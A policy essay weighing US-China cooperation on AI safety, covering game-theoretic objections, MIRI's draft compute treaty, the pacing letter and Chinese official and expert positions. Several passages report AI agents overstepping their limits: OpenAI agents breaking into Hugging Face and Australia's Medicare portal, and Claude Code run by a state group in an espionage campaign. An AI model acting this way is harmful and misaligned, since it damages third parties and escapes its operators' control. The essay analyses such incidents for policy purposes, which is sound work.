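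Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He said that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases.

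That proof offers little reassurance when two leading states compete, and frontier AI is close to such a contest. Other countries have laboratories and customers, but for Washington or Beijing, gaining ground on France would not do much to make up for falling behind the other. Snidal's point about coordination still holds for two states, and so does Powell's about what a rival can do with its gain. Together, these points leave room for cooperation on common terms and scales, but on little that a rival could turn into a weapon or a product.

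### Learning from what is shared

Opponents who care little for formulas often begin with leakage, though how large that danger is depends heavily on the area of research.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, cites a nuclear precedent for withholding cooperation. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. According to the paper, technology and trained people from such arrangements occasionally ended up in weapons programmes. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this example. The precedent is a fair reason for caution about sharing materials and training, but two delegations comparing test procedures would share much less.

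Researchers could test this objection before an exchange by giving the proposed material to engineers who have not seen it, setting them a task such as making a model better at cyberattacks, and comparing their results with those of a similar group working without it. Leakage is harder to detect afterwards, because a Chinese model that improved after a meeting might have improved anyway. Chinese laboratories read published American research, and Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese engineers already learn so much without an official exchange, a narrow one may add little.

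### Talks as a way to stall or bargain

A government that expects to catch up can gain from talks that produce no agreement if the talks delay measures against it. It can also use safety as a bargaining chip. Advocates of withholding cooperation say this already happened at the Geneva meeting in May 2024.

Seth Center, who led the American delegation to the last U.S.-China talks on AI, said the Americans took their instructions seriously, while the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise says that the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted. Both accounts come from the American side and describe a single meeting. Center thinks that since then, more Chinese researchers have come to take the dangers seriously, China's leaders have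 begun to speak about them a little more openly, and its companies' capable models have given the country more confidence.

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing's conduct reflects more than one delegation's instructions. They say China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to keep its partners from enforcing its obligations. They expect an AI agreement to work the same way, because American courts would hold American companies to it and the Communist Party would shield Chinese companies from it. They also argue that because China is behind in frontier models and the chips to run them, rules that slow everyone down would help it if it cheated.

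This is the harshest version of the case, and its evidence is weaker than its language suggests. The paper states that Beijing intends to cheat but cites no Chinese document or official saying so. Its historical examples are German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. Those agreements limited weapons, and the paper likewise argues against arms control and global governance of AI, rather than against an exchange of testing advice that either side could end the next day. China's conduct after its 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking would be a closer comparison.

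Outsiders can infer Beijing's motives from how its officials behave. If China is stalling, its delegations are likely to include few technical experts again, bring up chips whenever testing is on the agenda, and agree to further meetings more readily than to any specific work. If China instead sends people who test models and answer detailed questions, the objection that it is stalling is weaker. US government files would also show whether officials delayed a measure against China to protect a meeting.

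### Losing the will to compete

A government that is talking to its rival may compete less hard. Officials who want a summit to succeed may shelve a sanction, and legislators may see less need to pay for defences if the talks seem to be controlling the danger. After Versailles, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty and did too little about it, which Dodge and Hochberg blame on a failure of will.

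Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspects that Beijing hopes for something similar. At the council's *Media Briefing* (2026) after the Trump–Xi summit in September, he said that Xi wanted to lock in a stable relationship and make better use of that time than the United States did. Center describes a related danger. Chinese leaders hear the heads of American AI companies calling their systems unsafe, and may let Americans deal with that problem while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. But in Center's scenario the Americans slow down because of their own debate, which would continue even if Washington cancelled every meeting with Beijing.

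Export controls offer a partial test of whether talks weaken Washington's will to compete, since diplomacy seems most likely to soften that part of the competition. On 16 November 2026, two days before a leaders' summit in Shenzhen at which Trump was to meet Xi, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Talks had not weakened Washington's will on that occasion. But a single decision cannot rule the effect out, because measures that officials quietly drop before a summit leave far less trace than those they announce. A better test would compare the pace of new controls, and of spending on cyber defence, in the months around each meeting with the pace in quieter periods.

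### Keeping the lead and still talking

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI capability to China as broadly as possible and to develop its own as fast as it can. Denial offers an answer to the weakest-link problem. If Chinese laboratories cannot get the chips to build the most dangerous models, how carefully they would guard those models matters less. But this works only while the controls hold. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies will remain effective for five to ten years, and they describe existing enforcement as leaky. Reuters, for example, found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. If denial fails, the United States will face capable Chinese laboratories and know little about their safety work.

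In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He called for a narrow dialogue combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. After the September summit, VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported his view that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence.

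For McGuire, withholding cooperation is also a way to get better terms later. He hopes that pressure will eventually produce more than talk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as wanting safety agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings disagrees with that aim, which goes well beyond what many advocates of starting small propose.

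Bessent reasons similarly. In May he said that the American lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). On 20 November he told CNBC that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Yet in the same interview he praised an understanding with China that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and said that it had nothing to do with the competition. Ten days earlier he had warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, while looking forward to an exchange of testing practices and a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed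 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

His claim about defence rests partly on a mistake. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, a Brazilian report on the interview, reports him as saying that every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. But OpenAI's agents, which are American, attacked Hugging Face and got into Australia's Medicare portal. Dodge and Hochberg themselves recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, an American tool, to run most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. A lead over China does not stop an American agent from going astray, and a better American model can also do more harm if an attacker gains access to it.

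A lead can still give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave selected defenders access first. This protection depends on defenders repairing the flaws before a rival's model finds them. Center puts Chinese companies only a few months behind, and hospitals and local governments often take longer than that to update their systems.

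## The case that voluntary steps are too weak

A lead over China or an exchange of testing advice would not stop a laboratory from building a model that nobody can control, which supporters of binding limits think is the most important danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve the control problem before they build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. They also point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A test may therefore reveal a dangerous ability only once the model exists, and sharing the test with Beijing would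 not oblige either government to stop the next training run.

Competition discourages restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

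This argument is more persuasive to people who think a catastrophe is more likely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents evidently put the chance lower. Still, anyone who takes a 10 per cent chance seriously will find a voluntary step such as a seminar on red-teaming inadequate.

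### Why good compliance can prove little

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can answer that states usually keep their promises. In the early 1990s a group of political scientists and lawyers found that governments mostly complied with international agreements, even though hardly anyone punished violators. The group blamed breaches on vague wording, a lack of means or changes outside a government's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it proved little.

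Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She finds no more mistakes at its concerts than at those of a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing makes no difference. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

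Suppose the United States and China each pledge to share ten methods of testing AI models a year, and each country's laboratories already publish ten. Both governments would keep the pledge, and nothing would change. Now suppose they each pledge twenty, including some they would rather keep to themselves, and each delivers sixteen. Compliance falls to 80 per cent, but each side gets six methods it would not otherwise have seen.

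In the repeated game described earlier, a state that was going to publish anyway has no incentive to break a pledge to publish, however little its government cares about the future. Low-stakes cooperation can therefore be easy to sustain because it doesn't change what states do.

Agreements quickly become harder to sustain as they demand more of each side. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value each round at 95 per cent of the one before. If the two agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter both from cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement.

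Several agreements fit this pattern. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, reduced launchers but let the number of weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol called for came before states ratified it. Rules for oil tankers show that enforcement can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978, limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. Governments then required separate ballast tanks and could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

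One exception is the START agreement, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede this, though they suspect that the fall of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow wanted. Their argument also concerns agreements to cut back on something harmful, such as tariffs or weapons, so it applies less to a common scale for AI accidents, which can be useful even though neither side is tempted to abandon it.

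### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft controls AI mainly through its equipment, much as the tanker rules controlled oil pollution through ballast tanks. It limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
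| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

The ban would start below the scale developers had already reached in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take around a week to reach the lower threshold and nearly two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find clusters that a government failed to declare.

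The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undo a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes an agreement that would penalize any state or company that tried to build superintelligence. The penalties run from sanctions and visa bans to cyber or military attacks on the facility as a last resort. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. The US and Chinese governments would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. That council would have to approve short-notice inspections, so either government could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely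 on spying.

A binding treaty also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a breach. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap warships, as a precedent for strict numerical limits. But Downs and colleagues report that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly, that the United States missed most of the violations, and that domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

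The idea of such a treaty goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their version does not exist. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, but they were not endorsing MIRI's terms. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. There is more reason to fear leaks from Chinese inspectors in an American data centre than from a seminar on testing.

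### The pacing letter

People who build frontier models have been more willing to support a weaker request. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

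The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that these would be for use if future risks required them. So the letter asks for the means to impose a limit, and there is no limit yet for anyone to check. Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

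Somebody who wants to start small could sign this letter, since American and Chinese engineers could work on verification methods without a treaty. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter that goes further. It calls on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to let third parties verify it. The framework would still be voluntary, and the legislators do not see it as a replacement for government action.

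### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want to end the race without halting development. They argue that a country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses the cures and wealth it might bring. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and pool their researchers, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would put their AI investments into the project. The laboratory would adapt one base model into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running AI models roughly equally.

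Inspectors play little part in this plan. Goldstein and Salib reason that if the joint laboratory is the best in the world, each country knows it has access to the most advanced AI and need not worry about what the other is hiding. That holds only while the laboratory stays ahead. A government could combine what its researchers learned there with the work of a secret laboratory at home and overtake it. Someone would also have to count chips to confirm that computing power is divided equally, which brings back much of the inspection that MIRI's draft requires.

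Goldstein is a philosopher and Salib a law professor, and they name no government or company that backs the idea. The United States would have to give up its present lead to reach an even split, though such a split might seem ideal for states that worry about relative gains. Scher and colleagues reject joint development because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, whoever owns the laboratory.

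### Why governments choose informal agreements

Governments often have good reasons to avoid a treaty, even on grave matters. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that informal agreements let them act quickly and quietly, avoid a political fight over ratification, and revise or renounce the terms later. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement. The United States never ratified SALT II, but in 1981 the Reagan administration informally committed not to undercut the treaty if Moscow showed the same restraint. Reagan repeated the commitment in 1985, though he disliked the treaty and accused the Soviets of violating it. Downs and colleagues could reply that this commitment was easy to keep because SALT II required so little.

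Quick revision is especially useful for AI because a numerical threshold might be out of date before the Senate voted on it. MIRI's draft tries to allow for this by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold for thirty days in an emergency, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal distinguish how binding an agreement is from how precise it is and how much authority it gives an outside body, and each of these can vary separately. For example, Washington and Beijing could make a non-binding promise to give each other a week's notice of every training run above a stated size. That promise would be deep by Downs and colleagues' measure if neither government would have given notice without it. Abbott and Snidal add that softer arrangements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and help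 states cope with uncertainty.

Coercion may even weaken cooperation. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* draws on studies of individual contracts that give some evidence that outside penalties crowd out people's own efforts to make a deal work. This finding may not apply well to rival states, which have less goodwill to lose.

Informality makes commitments less clear. According to VOA, the understanding on military AI that Bessent praised does not appear in any written statement from the Trump-Xi talks. It needed no ratification, but outsiders cannot tell what either leader would count as a breach. Lipson observes that oral agreements rarely spell out promises in detail or cover what happens when circumstances change.

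### Trump's refusal in Shenzhen

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the word his administration uses for AI in general. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he added that his government would not allow it, though he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful watching.

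MIRI's draft cannot work without the United States, one of the two governments that would run it. The pacing letter's signatories also need Washington, since they address their request to it. Beijing's resistance to a slowdown is a further obstacle. Trump's position makes a treaty unlikely while he is president, but it does not make voluntary steps any more adequate to the danger.

MIRI expects that a crisis or a near miss could change the politics quickly. In the meantime it proposes a gradual path, beginning with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and would negotiate limits only later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised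 against taking smaller steps first because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". The gradual path overlaps a good deal with what advocates of starting small want. Its success depends on whether modest agreements between rivals tend to grow into binding ones.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a treaty need to show that superintelligence is dangerous, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the last two claims far less fully than the first. Supporters would also have to show that inspectors can detect cheating. A government could test this on its own territory by hiding a cluster of chips or a forbidden training run and sending a team to look for it. Even if inspectors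 detected most violations, governments might not act on the findings.

Supporters of voluntary steps need evidence of changed behaviour as well as kept promises. They could point to a laboratory that delayed a release, ran a test it had been skipping or reported an accident it would otherwise have hidden. They could then compare this with the laboratory's earlier conduct, or with similar laboratories outside the arrangement, to show that the arrangement caused the change. If both governments kept every promise for several years and nobody could find such a case, the most likely explanation would be that the promises required very little.

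## What Beijing asks of cooperation

Neither a treaty nor a voluntary arrangement can cover Chinese laboratories without Beijing's consent. The Chinese government has published its views on how countries should cooperate on AI. Scholars at Chinese universities and think tanks largely share those views but are more specific about what they want from Washington. The heads of Chinese AI companies talk more about their shortage of chips.

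### The official line

The main official text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The Chinese plan describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for global solidarity to keep it safe, controllable and fair. Beijing seems to mean that countries ought to treat powerful models as public goods, although they are not public goods in the economist's sense, because their owners can refuse to let others use them. Sharing the technology with poorer countries would then be part of the same task as making it safe.

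President Xi Jinping gave a fuller account at the same conference a year later, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). He said that AI must always remain under human control, that governments should recognise the important role of the United Nations, and that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also asked countries not to stretch national security too far, a complaint that could apply to American chip controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which averages fewer than ten a year for each of the well over one hundred such countries.

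"Human control" is ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. But Xi also spoke of "loss of control", his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. Arcesati is not sure that he shares Western safety researchers' worries. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, and she connects its new prominence with the progress of Chinese models.

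Beijing's promise to share access to AI also conflicts with containing dangerous models. Xi supports open-source AI, which lets poorer countries run Chinese models cheaply. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the US–China talks to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot take it back. An agreement to contain the most dangerous models would require Beijing to withhold some of what it has offered to share.

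### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among them. Iran, Vietnam and six other countries signed at the end of the month, according to National Business Daily's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). In early November, China became the first of 38 founding members to ratify the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that WAICO was still preparing for full operation, so it has no safety record to judge yet.

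WAICO is in some tension with Beijing's call for the United Nations to lead. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, while China Economic Review calls it an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to object. He spoke at the conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

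Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that WAICO was a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She thinks it may attract developing countries that cannot afford American models, though China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful. The US and China are unlikely to work on safety through WAICO, because Trump opposes "globalist regulation".

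### Why American offers look like traps

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the May 2026 newspaper report that quotes him, also says that the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as an academic question before turning to export controls. Sullivan believes that Xi and his foreign minister sincerely wanted to discuss the dangers, but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

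A limit that applies equally to both countries can still favour one of them. *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, The Decoder's report on a January 2026 conference in Beijing, puts American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's. A freeze on new data centres would preserve that gap. A freeze on new models might suit China better. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to ask what a proposed limit would freeze.

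American companies have added to the suspicion. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to narrow the American lead. Three weeks later it called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before. A commercial motive is doubtful, since a pause would delay the products that investors would be paying for. But anyone in Beijing who had read both the report and the call for a pause could easily see the pause as another way to hold China back.

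Sullivan also thinks Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that the race should be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If so, they would lose little from a limit on AGI alone. They would have more to fear from a limit broad enough to also cover the AI in their factories and robots.

### Chips

China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial of 12 November, accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It supports dialogue but calls on the United States to stop politicising technology and setting up opposing camps. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

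The two policies are logically compatible, since a state can refuse to sell its rival a powerful technology and still want to hear about the rival's accidents. The editorial has a stronger case about politics, because each new restriction probably makes it harder for Chinese officials who favour the talks to defend them at home.

An article on the Xi–Trump meeting, by three research assistants at a Fudan University centre for AI governance, treats chips as the most easily checked test of both sides' sincerity. Its own example shows that the result can be hard to interpret. The Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy them. The researchers blamed the American terms. Washington would take a share of the revenue, and the chips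 would pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering.

The researchers add that Beijing is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. Looser export controls might therefore not satisfy it, and it also objects to Washington setting the conditions. Chinese executives' complaints seem simpler, since at the January conference they named limited computing capacity and American export controls as their main obstacles. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, warned there that the gap with the United States might be widening.

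### Cai Cuihong's three principles

In May, Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, set out three principles for cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the AI Safety in China newsletter, summarises them and stresses that such views are not government policy.

Cai begins with reciprocity. She wants the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models, red-teaming and detecting deepfakes. But she says China would not accept a passive role under risk-assessment rules defined by the United States alone. If American testers asked to examine a DeepSeek model, for example, Cai would presumably expect an American laboratory to let Chinese testers run a comparable test on its own model.

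Her second principle is to limit the two countries' cooperation to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and autonomous systems that escape control. Security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. This limit would ease the fear that Washington might expand a narrow restriction into a broad one.

The third is openness, by which Cai means that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. This is harder to combine with a US–China arrangement. In the same week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Chinese writers demand both equality with Washington and equality for every country, which are different things.

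Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University is more critical of her own side. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she writes that Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has never published a clear agenda for them, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. She proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical group that meets regularly. She also notes that Chinese technology has reportedly already been useful in an American accident, when an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

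### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts are much less open to slowing AI down. On 3 December 2026, Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, relayed an account of a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where senior figures responded to recent calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

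Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Regulators who followed Gao's rule would then have to either wait until a model had crossed its limits or restrict a whole class of models as a precaution, and the second option comes close to the slowdown that Gao rejects.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

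Each government could make its own companies report accidents to it without asking anything of the other. Sharing those reports with a rival would bring back the temptation to hide embarrassing accidents.

### What a low-stakes arrangement can offer

Washington could satisfy the demands for equal status and shared authorship while giving up little. Suppose the two governments need a severity scale for AI accidents and a form for reporting them. As in the earlier example, the country whose draft both sides adopt gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. If the United States drafts both documents, it gains 6 and China gains 4, and by Grieco's formula Beijing refuses when its sensitivity to the gap exceeds 2. If each country drafts one document, the total is still 10, but both gain 5 and neither has a reason to refuse.

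A neutral host is also easy to arrange. Xiao asks for meetings online or in third countries, and wants researchers to be able to attend without fearing that it will cause trouble for their later travel or academic exchanges. The two countries could go some way towards openness by publishing their definitions and testing methods for others to use, though that would fall well short of the leading role Beijing wants for the United Nations.

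Xiao would also like governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. A two-week pause before each meeting, for example, would block new US measures for four weeks a year if there were two meetings, but for nearly half the year if meetings were monthly. The United States could accept such a rule for a few scheduled meetings without giving up any of its controls.

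Relief from the chip controls, by contrast, would have high stakes even if it came attached to a modest safety project, because Washington cannot recall a chip after selling it and the buyer can use it to train any model. Beijing has sometimes cooperated while the controls remained in force. It affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 and agreed to regular AI talks in 2026, although neither step required it to give up much.

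### The American reply

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He says that China did not choose to fall behind and that its laboratories have openly complained of having too little computing power. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern that worries Americans, in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Washington came to believe that its deals with Beijing on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage.

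The Fudan researchers treat chips as a test of sincerity, which lends this reply some support because it ties the safety talks to a commercial concession. But Chinese officials can want chips and still worry about accidents. Washington bargains too, and Bessent openly treats the American lead as leverage.

Beijing's rules for its own companies would be better evidence of its motives. In May it confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, though Lu describes its current requirements for the underlying models as modest. New rules could be mainly about political control, so their content matters. If Beijing made DeepSeek and its competitors test for loss of control and report accidents while the chip controls stayed in place, Americans would find it much harder to argue that Beijing brings up safety only to win concessions.

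## Which AI safety work can be shared without sharing capability

Cai Cuihong and Scott Bessent both want China and the United States to exchange ways of testing AI models. Opponents of cooperation fear that Chinese laboratories would gain better models as well as better tests. The United States faced a similar worry in the early 1960s, when it told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

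A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons as well as its own, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that the Americans shared basic PAL designs with the Soviets, and that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. Early PALs were simple enough that the Americans could explain how they worked without revealing sensitive information about the weapons themselves.

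PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, are close to an ideal case for sharing. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and a lock on a Soviet weapon made the Americans safer even if Moscow told them nothing in return. A more intricate device might have been harder to share, because explaining it could have revealed more about the warhead.

The gift's effect is harder to establish. RAND counts the cooperation as a success in its 2025 commentary but does not say how many Soviet weapons received locks as a result or name a launch that a lock prevented. Moscow also had its own reasons to stop officers from using warheads without permission, and might have developed locks without help.

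### How safety work can improve a model

Unlike a PAL, much AI safety work changes how the model itself behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that earn higher ratings. A developer can use the ratings to discourage help with weapons, but the same training can make the model better at ordinary tasks. RAND adds that RLHF can instil Communist Party ideology just as well as a belief in freedom and equality.

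A developer can also use a safety test as training material. For example, a developer with tasks that measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could train the model on those tasks until it succeeds.

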